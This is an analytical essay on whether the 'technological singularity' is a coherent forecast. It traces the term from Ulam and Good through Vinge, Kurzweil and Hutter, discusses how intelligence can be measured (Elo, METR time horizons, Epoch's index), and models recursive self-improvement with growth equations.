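# Is the singularity a coherent forecast about intelligence, or an empty word?

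## What does "singularity" mean when it is said of intelligence?

The technological singularity is a hypothetical future event or period in which machine intelligence, or technology as a whole, advances so far or so fast that human life changes beyond recognition. The idea goes back to the 1950s, and mathematicians, science-fiction writers, inventors and AI researchers have since used the term in several senses. Some mean a quantity that becomes infinite on a certain date. Others mean machines that design better machines, a limit to what humans can foresee, or simply a period of very fast change. A person can accept one of these ideas without accepting the rest, and evidence for one may be irrelevant to another.

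### The word from 1958 to 2024

The word entered the subject through an obituary, *John von Neumann 1903-1957* (Ulam, 1958), written by a friend of 25 years. Ulam recalled a conversation with the mathematician about how technology and the human way of life kept changing faster. In Ulam's paraphrase, this acceleration gave the appearance of approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on in the form people know. His account of the conversation is a single sentence, with no date, mechanism or mention of machine intelligence. Just before it, he describes von Neumann's worry that humanity's interests might change and its curiosity about science might cease. In mathematics, an "essential singularity" is a point near which a function swings so wildly that it comes arbitrarily close to every value, but Ulam did not indicate whether von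 Neumann meant the term strictly.

The statistician I. J. Good introduced machines into the discussion, though he wrote of an explosion rather than a singularity. Good (1962) argued from cost. If engineers could build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, they could probably build one with the latent intelligence of a baby for many times the money, and a baby Newton for a small percentage more. They would then educate it, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical machine. Good expected "an explosive development in science" at that stage.

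In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which later writers mostly date to 1965, Good (1966) turned this into an argument. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than humans can. Since humans designed the first one, it could design a machine better than itself. Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow, leaving human intelligence far behind. The argument supports a series of better machines, but it leaves open how much better each one is and how long each takes to build, which the word "explosion" makes easy to overlook.

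*Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* (Loosemore, 2011) describes an explosion as a rise from the human level to roughly 100 or 1,000 times that level, which in practice means making discoveries 100 or 1,000 times as fast. At 1,000 times, if all the gain were in speed of thought, an AI scientist could go from high-school physics to relativity in a day. Loosemore counts even a rise that takes a century as an explosion. This use of the word is broad but not eccentric. According to *What are the differences between a singularity*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano thinks an intelligence explosion is "very likely" but predicts a slow takeoff, meaning a gradual transition.

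More recent work keeps Good's term, "intelligence explosion," and specifies that AI systems would drive it by doing the research that produces better AI systems. Writers now often call this process recursive self-improvement. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes three versions by what AI would have to improve: software alone, software and chip technology, or software, chip technology, and chip production.

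Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, applied von Neumann's word to Good's machine. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) told a NASA-sponsored symposium that technology would soon create greater-than-human intelligence. He thought this could happen through computers, computer networks, very close links between people and machines, or biology. He called the event the Singularity because it is "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". Vinge added a claim about forecasters to Good's description of what happens to machines, and he reported that science-fiction writers already felt "an opaque wall across the future".

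Vinge thought von Neumann had ordinary progress in mind. For Vinge, superhuman intelligence was the essence of the Singularity, and without it people would get a glut of technical riches that they never properly absorbed. Good had thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century; Vinge said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He also wrote that if no Singularity were coming, hardware performance would level off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the complex design work that kept it rising.

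The inventor Ray Kurzweil then broadened the word again. *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of his book *The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil 2005), describes a future period of technological change fast and deep enough to transform human life irreversibly. This change includes smarter machines, longer lives and the merging of people with their technology. Kurzweil based his forecast on a "law of accelerating returns", under which each advance in a technology makes the next one easier. He estimated that the rate of technical innovation doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century will see about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000, roughly a thousand times as much as the twentieth century. *Review of Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* describes this meaning as vaguer than the older ones, which concerned superintelligence and the breakdown of prediction, and that seems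 right.

Kurzweil was definite that growth rates would stay finite, and that technology would only appear to expand at infinite speed, and only to people who had not enhanced themselves. Nearly twenty years later, in *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), he called the word a metaphor for humans' inability to comprehend such a radical change at their present level of intelligence. He kept his date of around 2045 and added that people will enhance their own minds quickly enough to adapt.

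### What the mathematical term means

The metaphor comes from mathematics. In the function y = 1/x, y grows as x shrinks toward zero. When x is 0.1, y is 10, and when x is 0.001, y is 1,000. y passes any given number before x reaches zero, and at zero the function has no value. Mathematicians call such a point a singularity.

The variable can also be time. A quantity proportional to 1/(T − t), where t is the present date and T is a fixed later date, passes every finite value before T. This is a finite-time singularity, and growth of this kind is called hyperbolic. In the more familiar exponential growth, a quantity doubles at regular intervals. It becomes very large but is finite on every date.

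The table shows two quantities that both start at 1 and reach 2 after two years. One grows exponentially, and the other grows hyperbolically with T four years after the start.

| Size reached | Exponential: length of the latest doubling | Exponential: time since the start | Hyperbolic: length of the latest doubling | Hyperbolic: time since the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 years | 2 years | 2 years | 2 years |
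| 4 | 2 years | 4 years | 1 year | 3 years |
| 8 | 2 years | 6 years | 6 months | 3.5 years |
| 16 | 2 years | 8 years | 3 months | 3.75 years |
| 1,024 | 2 years | 20 years | about 1.4 days | 4 years, less about 1.4 days |

Both quantities take two years to double the first time, so someone who watched only that doubling could not tell them apart. The exponential quantity keeps doubling every two years, so ten doublings take twenty years. The hyperbolic quantity doubles each time the wait until T halves, so it doubles infinitely many times within four years.

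Other curves lie in between. Growth is super-exponential if it eventually overtakes every exponential, but it need not reach infinity on any date. Kurzweil often speaks of "double" exponential growth, in which the rate of exponential growth itself grows exponentially. Each doubling then takes less time than the last, but the times shrink so slowly that their sum grows without limit, so the quantity stays finite forever.

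A steady exponential can't single out 2045, or any other year, as special. It has no "knee of the curve", Kurzweil's term for the stage at which an exponential trend turns explosive. The bend that appears on a graph moves when the vertical axis is rescaled. Kurzweil's thousandfold figure doesn't single out the twenty-first century either. If the rate of progress had always doubled every ten years, every century would contain 2 to the power of 10, or 1,024, times the progress of the century before it. A forecast for a particular year therefore has to rest on something other than the curve, such as the moment when machine intelligence overtakes the human brain, and on how well anyone can recognise that event.

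Physics supplied a different picture, and people often confuse the two. In theory, a black hole has a point of infinite density at its centre, which physicists call a singularity. The event horizon surrounds it. No light escapes from inside this surface, so an outside observer can't see what happens there. Kurzweil points out that the horizon has a finite size and that the forces are finite anywhere someone could measure them. Vinge's limit of prediction is much more like the horizon than the centre, because it concerns what an observer can find out and doesn't require any quantity to become infinite.

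### An explosion need not be a singularity

*Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) distinguishes an intelligence explosion from an intelligence singularity, which most earlier writing does not. Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist who works on formal theories of intelligence, defines an explosion as a rapid increase of intelligence far beyond the human level. He reserves "singularity" for an infinite change in an observable quantity in finite time, so an intelligence singularity would mean reaching infinite intelligence in finite time. If machines went from the human level to a thousand times that level in a year and then stopped for good, that would be an explosion but not a singularity. Hutter thinks the laws of physics will probably rule out a singularity in the strict sense, but that converting the whole planet into the most efficient possible computer would still come close enough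 to deserve the name.

Hutter also separates both ideas from a speed explosion, a rapid rise in how fast thinking runs. He deliberately leaves the boundary between speed and intelligence unclear, so he doesn't settle whether a program is more intelligent than a slower one that gives the same output for every input. In 1993, Vinge doubted that a dog's mind run at very high speed would reach any human insight, even after a thousand years of dog life. Loosemore counts speed as a real gain in intelligence because human-level thinking would be more effective if it happened a thousand times faster. A forecast that machines will think a thousand times faster than people could therefore come true while people still disagreed about whether intelligence had exploded.

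### Three schools, and where they collide

The best-known attempt to sort out these meanings is a short essay by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007). He divided singularity talk into three schools and gave each a modest core claim and an ambitious strong claim.

He assigns the accelerating change school to Kurzweil. Its core claim is that technological change feeds on itself and speeds up, so that the recent past is a poor guide to how much change lies ahead. Its strong claim is that technology follows smooth curves, typically exponential ones, which let forecasters predict fairly precisely when artificial intelligence and other inventions will arrive.

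The core claim of Vinge's event horizon school is that human brains have produced all progress so far, and that a future shaped by better minds will differ in kind from anything before it. Its strong claim is that predicting a superhuman mind takes a mind at least as good, so the future after such minds appear is absolutely unpredictable.

Yudkowsky places both Good and himself in the intelligence explosion school, so he is not neutral. The school's core claim is that minds produce technology, and once technology can produce better minds, the process feeds back on itself. The strong claim is that each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction, and intelligence then surges far past the human level before physical limits stop it.

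Yudkowsky observed that the core claims support one another, while the strong claims tend to contradict one another. His example is Moore's law, the long-running trend by which computing power doubles every couple of years or less. Suppose a forecaster extends that trend to 2099, past the arrival of machines smarter than people. Under the strong event horizon claim, no one can make this forecast reliably, because it requires outguessing a superior mind. Under the strong intelligence explosion claim, the forecast is wrong, because progress should outpace the old trend once fast machines do the research. The two claims also conflict with each other, since a person who holds that the future after superhuman intelligence is absolutely unpredictable can't consistently predict that intelligence will surge until it meets physical limits.

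The labels fit claims better than people, since Vinge's 1993 paper draws on all three schools. He extrapolated a steady trend in computer hardware to get his thirty-year estimate, expected superhuman minds to create still greater minds at shorter and shorter intervals, and held that human models fail once such minds exist. These claims are fairly consistent, because he used the hardware trend only to estimate when the event would come and didn't extend it further. Yudkowsky credits Vinge with coining the word, but Ulam used it in print 35 years before the NASA symposium, and Vinge quotes him.

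### What a forecast has to supply

Yudkowsky also objected to definitions that lead to no conclusions. An old FAQ from the Extropians, a futurist movement, defined the Singularity as the time when technological development is at its fastest, just before it starts to slow. He argued that a thesis needs premises and conclusions as well as a definition.

A forecast needs somewhat more, because it has to be able to fail. A coherent forecast about the growth of intelligence has four parts:

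1. a quantity, with a measure of it, meaning a rule that assigns numbers to levels of intelligence or capability;
2. a pattern of growth, such as exponential or hyperbolic;
3. a date, or a condition that sets the growth off;
4. an observation that would count against the forecast, and someone in a position to make that observation.

The claim that the number of transistors on the best chips will double every two years until 2030 is clearly a coherent forecast. Engineers can count transistors, the pattern and the date are explicit, and a year or two without growth would count against it.

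Each part is harder to specify when the forecast is about intelligence. Loosemore concedes that nobody has a measure of general intelligence that is precise, objective and extensible beyond the human range. He relies instead on a common-sense idea of machines as far beyond people as people are beyond mice. That may be enough to recognise a very large rise afterwards, but distinguishing exponential from hyperbolic growth requires a numerical measure to show how long each doubling takes. A forecast can reasonably give a triggering condition instead of a date, as in "Once machines can do all AI research, an explosion will follow", but it can't be refuted until that condition is met.

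The fourth part specifies an observer, which most forecasts don't need because anyone can check them. Hutter gives a reason to require one here. He distinguishes insiders, the software minds that take part in the speed-up, from outsiders, the ordinary humans who watch. If everything around the insiders speeds up at the same rate as their thoughts, they notice no change, while the outsiders may see only activity too fast to follow. If neither group experiences an intelligence explosion, Hutter asks, "has one actually happened?"

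Von Neumann's remark supplies little of these four parts beyond an acceleration, and it leaves open what it would take for human affairs to stop being "as we know them". Good names a triggering condition, the first ultraintelligent machine, and implies that he would be wrong if such a machine appeared and could not improve on its own design. He gives no measure of intelligence and no rate for the explosion. Vinge gives a range of years for the arrival of superhuman intelligence and a sign that would indicate the forecast was failing. About what comes afterwards, he claims mainly that present models will not work, and whether anyone could check that depends on how completely prediction breaks down. Kurzweil gives many measures of computing power, a growth curve and a date, but it is unclear whether any of them measures the transformation of human life that he means by "singularity". Hutter's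 intelligence singularity has the most exact pattern of the five, but it lacks a date, a scale on which infinite intelligence would be more than an artifact of the numbering, and someone who could observe it.

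## Can intelligence be measured well enough for its growth to have a shape?

There are two problems with putting numbers on intelligence. First, people disagree about what intelligence is. Second, even if they agreed well enough to rank every mind and machine by intelligence, the ranking wouldn't determine what number to give each one. According to Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a mathematical paper on AI systems that improve AI, the first problem is widely recognised and the second much less so.

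Hutter points to a collection of more than 70 definitions of intelligence. One of the deeper splits between them is whether intelligence is what a mind can do or its capacity to learn. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Legg and Hutter ask whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult. The child learns new things quickly, but the adult can do far more, so the adult ranks higher on the first view and the child may rank higher on the second.

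AI researchers have the same dispute. Most benchmarks measure the share of tasks a system gets right. The AI researcher François Chollet, whose view Forethought describes, thinks intelligence is the ability to learn many skills efficiently, which means measuring capability per unit of input, such as training data or computing power. By that standard, a model that doubles its score with a hundred times as much data may have become less intelligent. Even if researchers settled this dispute, they would still have to decide how much weight to give arithmetic compared with writing or planning before they could rank anything.

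### What a ranking leaves open

In the 1940s the psychologist S. S. Stevens sorted scales by how much information their numbers carry. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* sets out his classification. Three of his types matter here. An ordinal scale gives only an order. On the Mohs scale of hardness, a mineral rated 10 is harder than one rated 9, but the step from 9 to 10 need not equal the step from 1 to 2. On an interval scale, such as Celsius, equal steps represent equal differences, but the zero is arbitrary, so 20 degrees isn't twice as hot as 10. A ratio scale, such as length in metres or temperature in kelvins, has a true zero, so one value can meaningfully be called twice another.

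The scale types differ in how freely someone can renumber things without losing information, and this determines which claims about growth make sense.

| Scale | Example | Permitted renumbering | Claims about growth that make sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Mohs hardness | Any that keeps the order | "It rose"; "it overtook people" |
| Interval | Celsius | Multiply by a positive number, add a constant | Also "it gained twice as much this year as last year" |
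| Ratio | Kelvin, length | Multiply by a positive number | Also "it doubled"; "its doubling time is constant" |

Suppose four AI systems are released a year apart, each more intelligent than the last. One person numbers them 1, 2, 3 and 4 and sees steady growth. Another numbers them 1, 2, 4 and 8 and sees exponential growth. A third numbers them 1, 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875 and sees progress levelling off just below 2. All three numberings are legitimate because they preserve the ranking. *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) recounts Stevens's argument that people should use only statistics that stay the same under every legitimate renumbering. If intelligence can only be ranked, "exponential" fails this test, and so does "infinite by 2045", because a renumbering can fit an endless scale between 0 and 1.

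Psychologists' tests of human intelligence do little more than rank people. Open Measure's wiki entry *Basic Empirical Operations* describes them as ordinal scales that try to approximate interval scales. The usual IQ score gives a person's place in a human population. Testers set the average at 100 and space the scores so that about one person in 740 reaches 145. It's hard to see what an IQ of 1,000 would mean for a machine, since there is no population in which it could hold that place.

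### One improvement, several curves

Chess players have better numbers than this because they play each other, and the results show more than who ranks above whom. As Forethought explains, the usual chess rating, Elo, is the logarithm of a more basic quantity, a player's "strength", and the odds that one player beats another are the ratio of their strengths. Under the usual convention, a lead of 400 Elo points means odds of ten to one.

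Imagine a program that gains 100 points a year while its opponent stays the same. The table leaves draws aside.

| Years | Lead in Elo | Odds of winning | Share of games won |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 400 | 10 to 1 | 90.9% |
| 8 | 800 | 100 to 1 | 99.0% |
| 12 | 1,200 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |

The program improves linearly in Elo and exponentially in its odds of winning, but its share of games won almost stops rising after four years. Papers sometimes contrast chess with other fields by saying that chess programs improve only linearly. Forethought replies that it would be just as accurate to say they improve exponentially.

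Hutter uses chess to show that a change of measure alone can produce a singularity. Perfect play exists in chess, at least in theory, so we can give the perfect program an intelligence of 1. Suppose that at each time t before 1, the best program available has intelligence t, so that programs improve steadily and reach perfection at time 1. If we instead measure intelligence by 1/(1 − I), where I is the original score, the same programs, playing the same chess, score 10 when t is 0.9, 100 when t is 0.99 and 1,000 when t is 0.999. Their scores pass every finite number before time 1.

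Hutter thinks this mathematical singularity probably wouldn't come with a real intelligence explosion. He finds the original scale more plausible because a program at t + 0.001 is only slightly more intelligent than one at t, and the perfect program is only 1,000 times more intelligent than one at 0.001. That fits most people's intuition. But "1,000 times more intelligent" assumes a ratio scale, and the example puts that assumption in doubt. A chess player who thinks the last few errors are by far the hardest to remove could reasonably prefer the second scale.

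Engineers use much the same formula for ordinary purposes. A machine that gets 90% of its tasks right fails about once every 10 tasks, and one that gets 99% right fails about once every 100. If each task takes a fixed time, the mean time between failures is proportional to 1/(1 − reliability), which goes to infinity as reliability reaches 100%. Forethought uses this case to show that a quantity can become infinite in finite time without anything impossible happening, since the machine has only stopped making mistakes at one kind of task.

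### A measure with a ceiling

The most ambitious attempt to put intelligence on a single scale is AI researchers Legg and Hutter's measure. Informally, they define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment is anything an agent can act on that returns observations and rewards. One of their examples is a game in which a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, the best policy is always to guess one. An intelligent player would notice if the coins were biased and change the guess.

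The formal measure adds up an agent's performance over every environment that a computer could simulate:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment. V is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, and Legg and Hutter allow only environments where the total can never exceed 1. K is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so simple environments count for more. The weights add up to at most 1, so no agent can score above 1.

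The measure gives some sensible results. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue scores very low because it excels in one fairly complex environment and fails in the rest. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have led to rewards would score higher.

But nobody can compute K exactly, only approximate it, and Legg and Hutter concede that it's usually difficult to establish which of two sophisticated agents scores higher. K also depends on the programming language. Switching languages changes it by at most a fixed number of bits, which Legg and Hutter expect to be small for reasonable choices, but a ten-bit difference can change an environment's weight by a factor of 1,024. The preference for simple environments comes from Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest hypothesis consistent with the data is best. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025)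 rejects this appeal to Occam's razor. Weighting the environments differently changes the scores, and perhaps the ranking of agents.

The scale's ceiling seems to make an intelligence explosion impossible. That ceiling is AIXI, a theoretical agent that always takes the action with the highest expected future reward, given everything it has observed and every environment it might be in. No computer can run AIXI, though real agents might get ever closer to it.

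The further people are below a ceiling on intelligence, the less that ceiling rules out. In tic-tac-toe, people easily learn perfect play, so a machine a million times faster can't do better. In chess, perfect play exists but is far beyond any existing computer, so programs can keep improving. Hutter doubts that humans are close to the top of the Legg–Hutter scale, but he can't rule it out. If they are far below it, machines could still rise rapidly and far beyond the human level, which is all an intelligence explosion requires. He adds that a tiny advantage near the top might decide which agents survive or hold power, much as a split second can decide a race.

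So the ceiling rules out an infinite score on this measure, but it doesn't rule out an explosion. Any renumbering that preserves the ranking will still have a best possible agent, but that agent is a finite distance above us only because of the numbers Legg and Hutter chose. Hutter's 1/(1 − I) rescaling, adjusted so that AIXI takes the place of perfect play, would make the distance infinite.

### The same problem in real AI systems

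Researchers who track AI progress have had to choose how to measure it. Two of the best-known measures are the time horizon, from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research institute Epoch AI.

METR measures or estimates how long a skilled person takes to do each of a set of computer tasks, mostly in software engineering and AI research. It runs each model about eight times on each task, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. It then fits an S-shaped curve on which the model's chance of success falls as the logarithm of the task's length rises. The 50% time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which the model would succeed half the time. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) stresses that this is not how long an AI can work on its own.

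Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes an index that combines many benchmarks. A model counts as more capable if it does well on difficult benchmarks, and a benchmark counts as more difficult if capable models do badly on it. Because capability and difficulty depend on each other, a computer can estimate both sets of numbers at once. The method comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different exams. A model's predicted score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve that depends on the gap between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty.

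Three OpenAI models appear on both scales.

| Model | Release | METR 50% time horizon | Epoch Capabilities Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 125.8 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 minutes | 147.1 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 150.0 |

Progress in the summer of 2025 seems to have sped up a great deal when measured in minutes, but it slowed slightly on Epoch's index. The horizon grew by about 5 minutes a month between GPT-4 and o3, and by about 23 minutes a month between o3 and GPT-5. Over the same periods, growth on the index fell from about 0.85 points a month to 0.73. Still, the two sets of figures agree quite well. The horizon doubled about every five months in both periods, and each doubling went with roughly four points on the index, so the same progress is close to exponential in minutes and close to linear in points. Three models are far too few to establish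 a trend, but they show that progress can speed up on one scale without speeding up on the other.

The two methods are more similar than their results look. Both estimate something like an Elo rating, with tasks in place of opponents. Epoch publishes the rating itself, on a convenient scale, while METR publishes a number of minutes whose logarithm corresponds to the rating. If METR had published the logarithm, its curve would be nearly straight, like Epoch's.

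The scale of Epoch AI's index is arbitrary. Epoch set Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from the AI company Anthropic, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, much as the freezing and boiling points of water fix Celsius, so it makes no sense to say that GPT-5 is 19% more capable than GPT-4. A gain of 10 points should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, but Epoch warns that other things people care about may not be linear in points. When Epoch launched the index, 5 points corresponded roughly to one doubling of METR's horizon.

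*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which sets out the method behind the index, proposes using it to detect sudden accelerations in AI capability. The index could work well as a warning, but any acceleration it shows depends on which differences in capability Epoch chose to treat as equal steps. A different choice could hide that acceleration or create one where the index had none.

METR's unit has the advantage that minutes form a ratio scale, so "the horizon doubled" is a meaningful statement about the length of tasks. But we can't tell from the minutes whether a model that can do tasks twice as long is twice as intelligent.

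Even the minutes depend on which tasks METR includes. The horizons in the table come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), which enlarged the collection from 170 tasks to 228. Mainly because of the new tasks, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and GPT-4's fell by 35%, so GPT-5's went from about 26 times GPT-4's to about 61 times. The uncertainty is also large, with a range of 117 to 480 minutes for GPT-5. People had been timed on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and METR estimated the times for the rest.

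All these horizons also predate a correction. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (March 2026) reports that fixing a mistake in the statistical model lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and affected earlier models less. A full 20% cut would leave GPT-5 at about 171 minutes, still about 49 times GPT-4's uncorrected figure. The contrast between the two scales would still be clear, but a precise claim about the shape of the curve might not hold.

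### What survives a change of measure

Forethought argues that even when measures disagree this much, one important claim about the shape of growth is safer than the others. Whether growth is super-exponential often depends on the measure, but whether it reaches a finite-time singularity depends on it much less.

The hyperbolic quantity in the earlier table shows why. Its base-2 logarithm rises by 1 with each doubling, so it grows far more slowly, reaching only 10 when the original quantity reaches 1,024. But the original doubles infinitely many times before the end of the fourth year, so the logarithm also passes every finite number by then, and the singularity stays on the same date. The logarithm of an ordinary exponential, by contrast, is a straight line.

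Forethought calls two measures "similar" if each grows without limit whenever the other does. If one measure has a singularity, any similar measure has one at the same time. Elo and the odds of winning are similar, so a forecaster can use either to ask whether chess programs are heading for a singularity. The share of games won isn't similar to either, because it can't exceed 100%. Hutter's two chess scales aren't similar to each other, and neither are reliability and the mean time between failures.

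Physicists faced a comparable problem with black holes. Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 mathematical description of a black hole had singularities at both the event horizon and the centre. Physicists took decades to establish that the one at the horizon was an artefact of his coordinates and disappears in better-chosen ones. The one at the centre remains in any coordinates. Forethought borrows the physicists' terms and calls the removable kind a coordinate singularity and the other kind an essential singularity. (This sense of "essential" differs from the one in pure mathematics that von Neumann may have had in mind.) A familiar coordinate singularity is the North Pole, where longitude is undefined although the ice is ordinary.

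An infinite mean time between failures is a coordinate singularity, because it disappears when someone measures reliability instead. METR's horizon could behave similarly. Forethought points out that if the horizon became infinite, a system could do the benchmark's kinds of task with perfect reliability, however long they were. It might still be bad at learning from a few examples or having original ideas, and another system might solve much harder problems with much less computing power. Even unlimited computing efficiency might not help with work whose quality no algorithm can check, because much recent progress has come from training on problems with checkable answers.

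An essential singularity in intelligence is much harder to define. Physicists can calculate the curvature of space and time near a black hole in ways that don't depend on the coordinates, and that curvature becomes infinite at the centre. Intelligence has no accepted measure of this kind. A forecaster could require every reasonable measure of intelligence to become infinite at the same time, but people who disagree about what intelligence is would then disagree about which measures are reasonable.

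Forethought's result is correct, but it covers only a claim that hardly anyone makes. In the same paper, Forethought doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite, and acknowledges that its classification of growth depends on what happens as time or capability goes to infinity. The result does not cover the claims people do make, such as that progress will be faster than exponential for a decade or that machines will be 1,000 times as intelligent as humans. Those claims need a named measure whose units mean something on their own, such as minutes of human work. A forecast using that measure can have a definite shape, but it is about minutes of work rather than intelligence.

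### Do humans and machines climb the same ladder?

A more basic objection is that human and machine intelligence can't be ranked on one scale. In the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026), Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter write that asking which is more intelligent "does not compute", because "There is no single ladder that humans and machines are climbing." They argue that human intelligence is inseparable from having a body, needs and a life to lead, none of which an AI model has. AI already far exceeds people at some tasks and is hopeless at others that any child can do.

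Some statistical work supports them. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* places humans and AI models on a single scale like Epoch's, but calls this "arguably quite objectionable". Some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for AI models, so no single difficulty rating for a benchmark can be right for both. The analysis therefore gives each test-taker four abilities instead of one. It also cites a finding by Epoch that scores seem to reflect more than one dimension even when only AI models are compared.

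But comparing intelligence doesn't always require a single scale. If one system is better than another at every task, it comes out ahead however anyone weights the tasks. Good defined his ultraintelligent machine this way, so Riemer and Peter's objection doesn't make the idea incoherent. The difference between a body and a program doesn't settle much either, since people and programs can take the same exam. The uneven performance that Riemer and Peter describe is a better argument, but it is a fact about particular systems, and later ones may be less uneven.

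Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023) offers a looser defence, comparing intelligence with strength. The boxer Mike Tyson is stronger than Alexander's grandmother, because he would win at lifting, boxing, wrestling and nearly anything else. There may be no answer to whether he is stronger than the bodybuilder Arnold Schwarzenegger. "Strength" is still a useful word, because the abilities it covers tend to go together. Grip strength in one hand correlates with grip strength in the other at 0.76. Likewise, scores on the verbal and mathematical halves of the SAT, the American college entrance test, correlate at 0.72, and GPT-4 did better on both halves than GPT-2 and GPT-3.

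Alexander thinks this is enough for an intelligence explosion to be coherent. If a box of steroids had a lid that only a strong person could open, strength could lead to more strength, and nobody would need an exact definition of strength to understand how. He says this doesn't show that an explosion will happen. I think his argument answers the charge of incoherence, but a bundle of correlated abilities supports only a rough order with gaps. Such an order gives meaning to "far more intelligent than any human" but not to "twice as intelligent every year".

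The objection is strongest against forecasts that compare machines with people on a single number, such as Loosemore's 100 or 1,000 times the human level. It is weaker against the idea of machines that design better machines, because that process depends on their skill at AI research, not on whether they can do everything a child can. Research ability could climb steeply while other abilities stall, in which case each would have its own growth curve.

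## What would make intelligence grow without limit in a finite time?

Suppose researchers have settled on a measure of machine capability and call it A. The standard way to model machines that design better machines is to let the speed at which A grows depend on A itself:

dA/dt = k × A^r

The left side is the speed of growth, and the constant k sets the overall pace. The exponent r describes how strongly present capability speeds up further progress. When A doubles, growth becomes 2^r times as fast. If r is 0, better machines don't speed up growth, and A gains the same amount every year. If r is 1, doubling A doubles the speed of growth, and A grows exponentially. If r is above 1, doubling A more than doubles the speed of growth, and A becomes infinite on a definite date.

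The case r = 2 is easy to solve. If k and the starting value of A are both 1, then dA/dt = A², and 1/A changes at the constant rate −(dA/dt)/A² = −1. Since 1/A starts at 1, it equals 1 − t, so A = 1/(1 − t). This is the hyperbolic curve 1/(T − t) described earlier, with the singularity at time 1.

The table gives the results for other values of r, again with k and the starting value at 1.

| r | Type of growth | Time to reach 1,000 | Time to reach infinity |
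|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Linear | 999 | Never |
| 0.5 | Quadratic | 61 | Never |
| 1 | Exponential | 6.9 | Never |
| 1.1 | Hyperbolic | 5.0 | 10 |
| 1.5 | Hyperbolic | 1.94 | 2 |
| 2 | Hyperbolic | 0.999 | 1 |

In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003), the roboticist Hans Moravec worked out what happens as r approaches 1 from above. The blow-up comes at time 1/(r − 1), which is 10 when r is 1.1 and 100 when r is 1.01. It comes later and later as r falls, but disappears only when r is exactly 1.

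### What r stands for

Economists have a standard account of what determines r, which they developed to explain economic growth. Forethought's paper on the dynamics of intelligence explosions starts from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, L is the amount of research labour and δ is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ is at most 1 and allows for duplicated effort and the difficulty of coordination. If λ is 0.7, twice as many researchers get only about 1.6 times as much done. The exponent β is above 0 and allows for ideas getting harder to find. If β is 0.4, each doubling of A cuts the percentage growth a fixed group of researchers can achieve by about a quarter.

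With a fixed number of human researchers, r is 1 − β, which is below 1, so technology can't sustain even exponential growth. AI could change this by doing the research. If A measures how efficiently AI uses computing power, doubling A lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. The labour L then grows in proportion to A, and r becomes 1 + λ − β. So r is above 1 if λ is greater than β, that is, if the extra labour from each improvement more than makes up for the greater difficulty of the next one. The made-up values above give an r of 1.3.

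This version of the model describes growth in the number of AI researchers, not in their intelligence. Forethought calls the result a labour explosion and thinks it may be a lower limit on what could happen, because AI systems could also work on making themselves more intelligent. There is still no model of that process, so the best-developed mathematics of the "intelligence explosion" doesn't cover growth in intelligence itself.

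The philosopher Nick Bostrom expressed the same idea in *Superintelligence* (2014), where he wrote that intelligence grows at a rate equal to optimisation power divided by recalcitrance. Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort put into improving a system, and recalcitrance is how little the system improves in response. If a system supplies all of its own optimisation power and its recalcitrance stays constant, r is 1. Bostrom considered a case in which recalcitrance falls in inverse proportion to the system's power, which makes r 2. According to *Summary: Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad finds this implausible because fifty years of better hardware have brought diminishing gains in intelligence. If he is right that recalcitrance has been rising, and it keeps rising as systems become more capable, r is below 1.

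### Infinity in four years

A simpler argument reaches infinity by adding up rounds of improvement. So far, human engineers have kept Moore's law going. Suppose AI systems take over their work, and each doubling of computing power makes those systems think twice as fast. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year, the third six months and the fourth three months:

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

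These doublings match those of the hyperbolic quantity in the earlier table of exponential and hyperbolic growth, so the curve has r = 2 and k = ¼ per year. This is a pure speed explosion, since the AI researchers only need to become faster.

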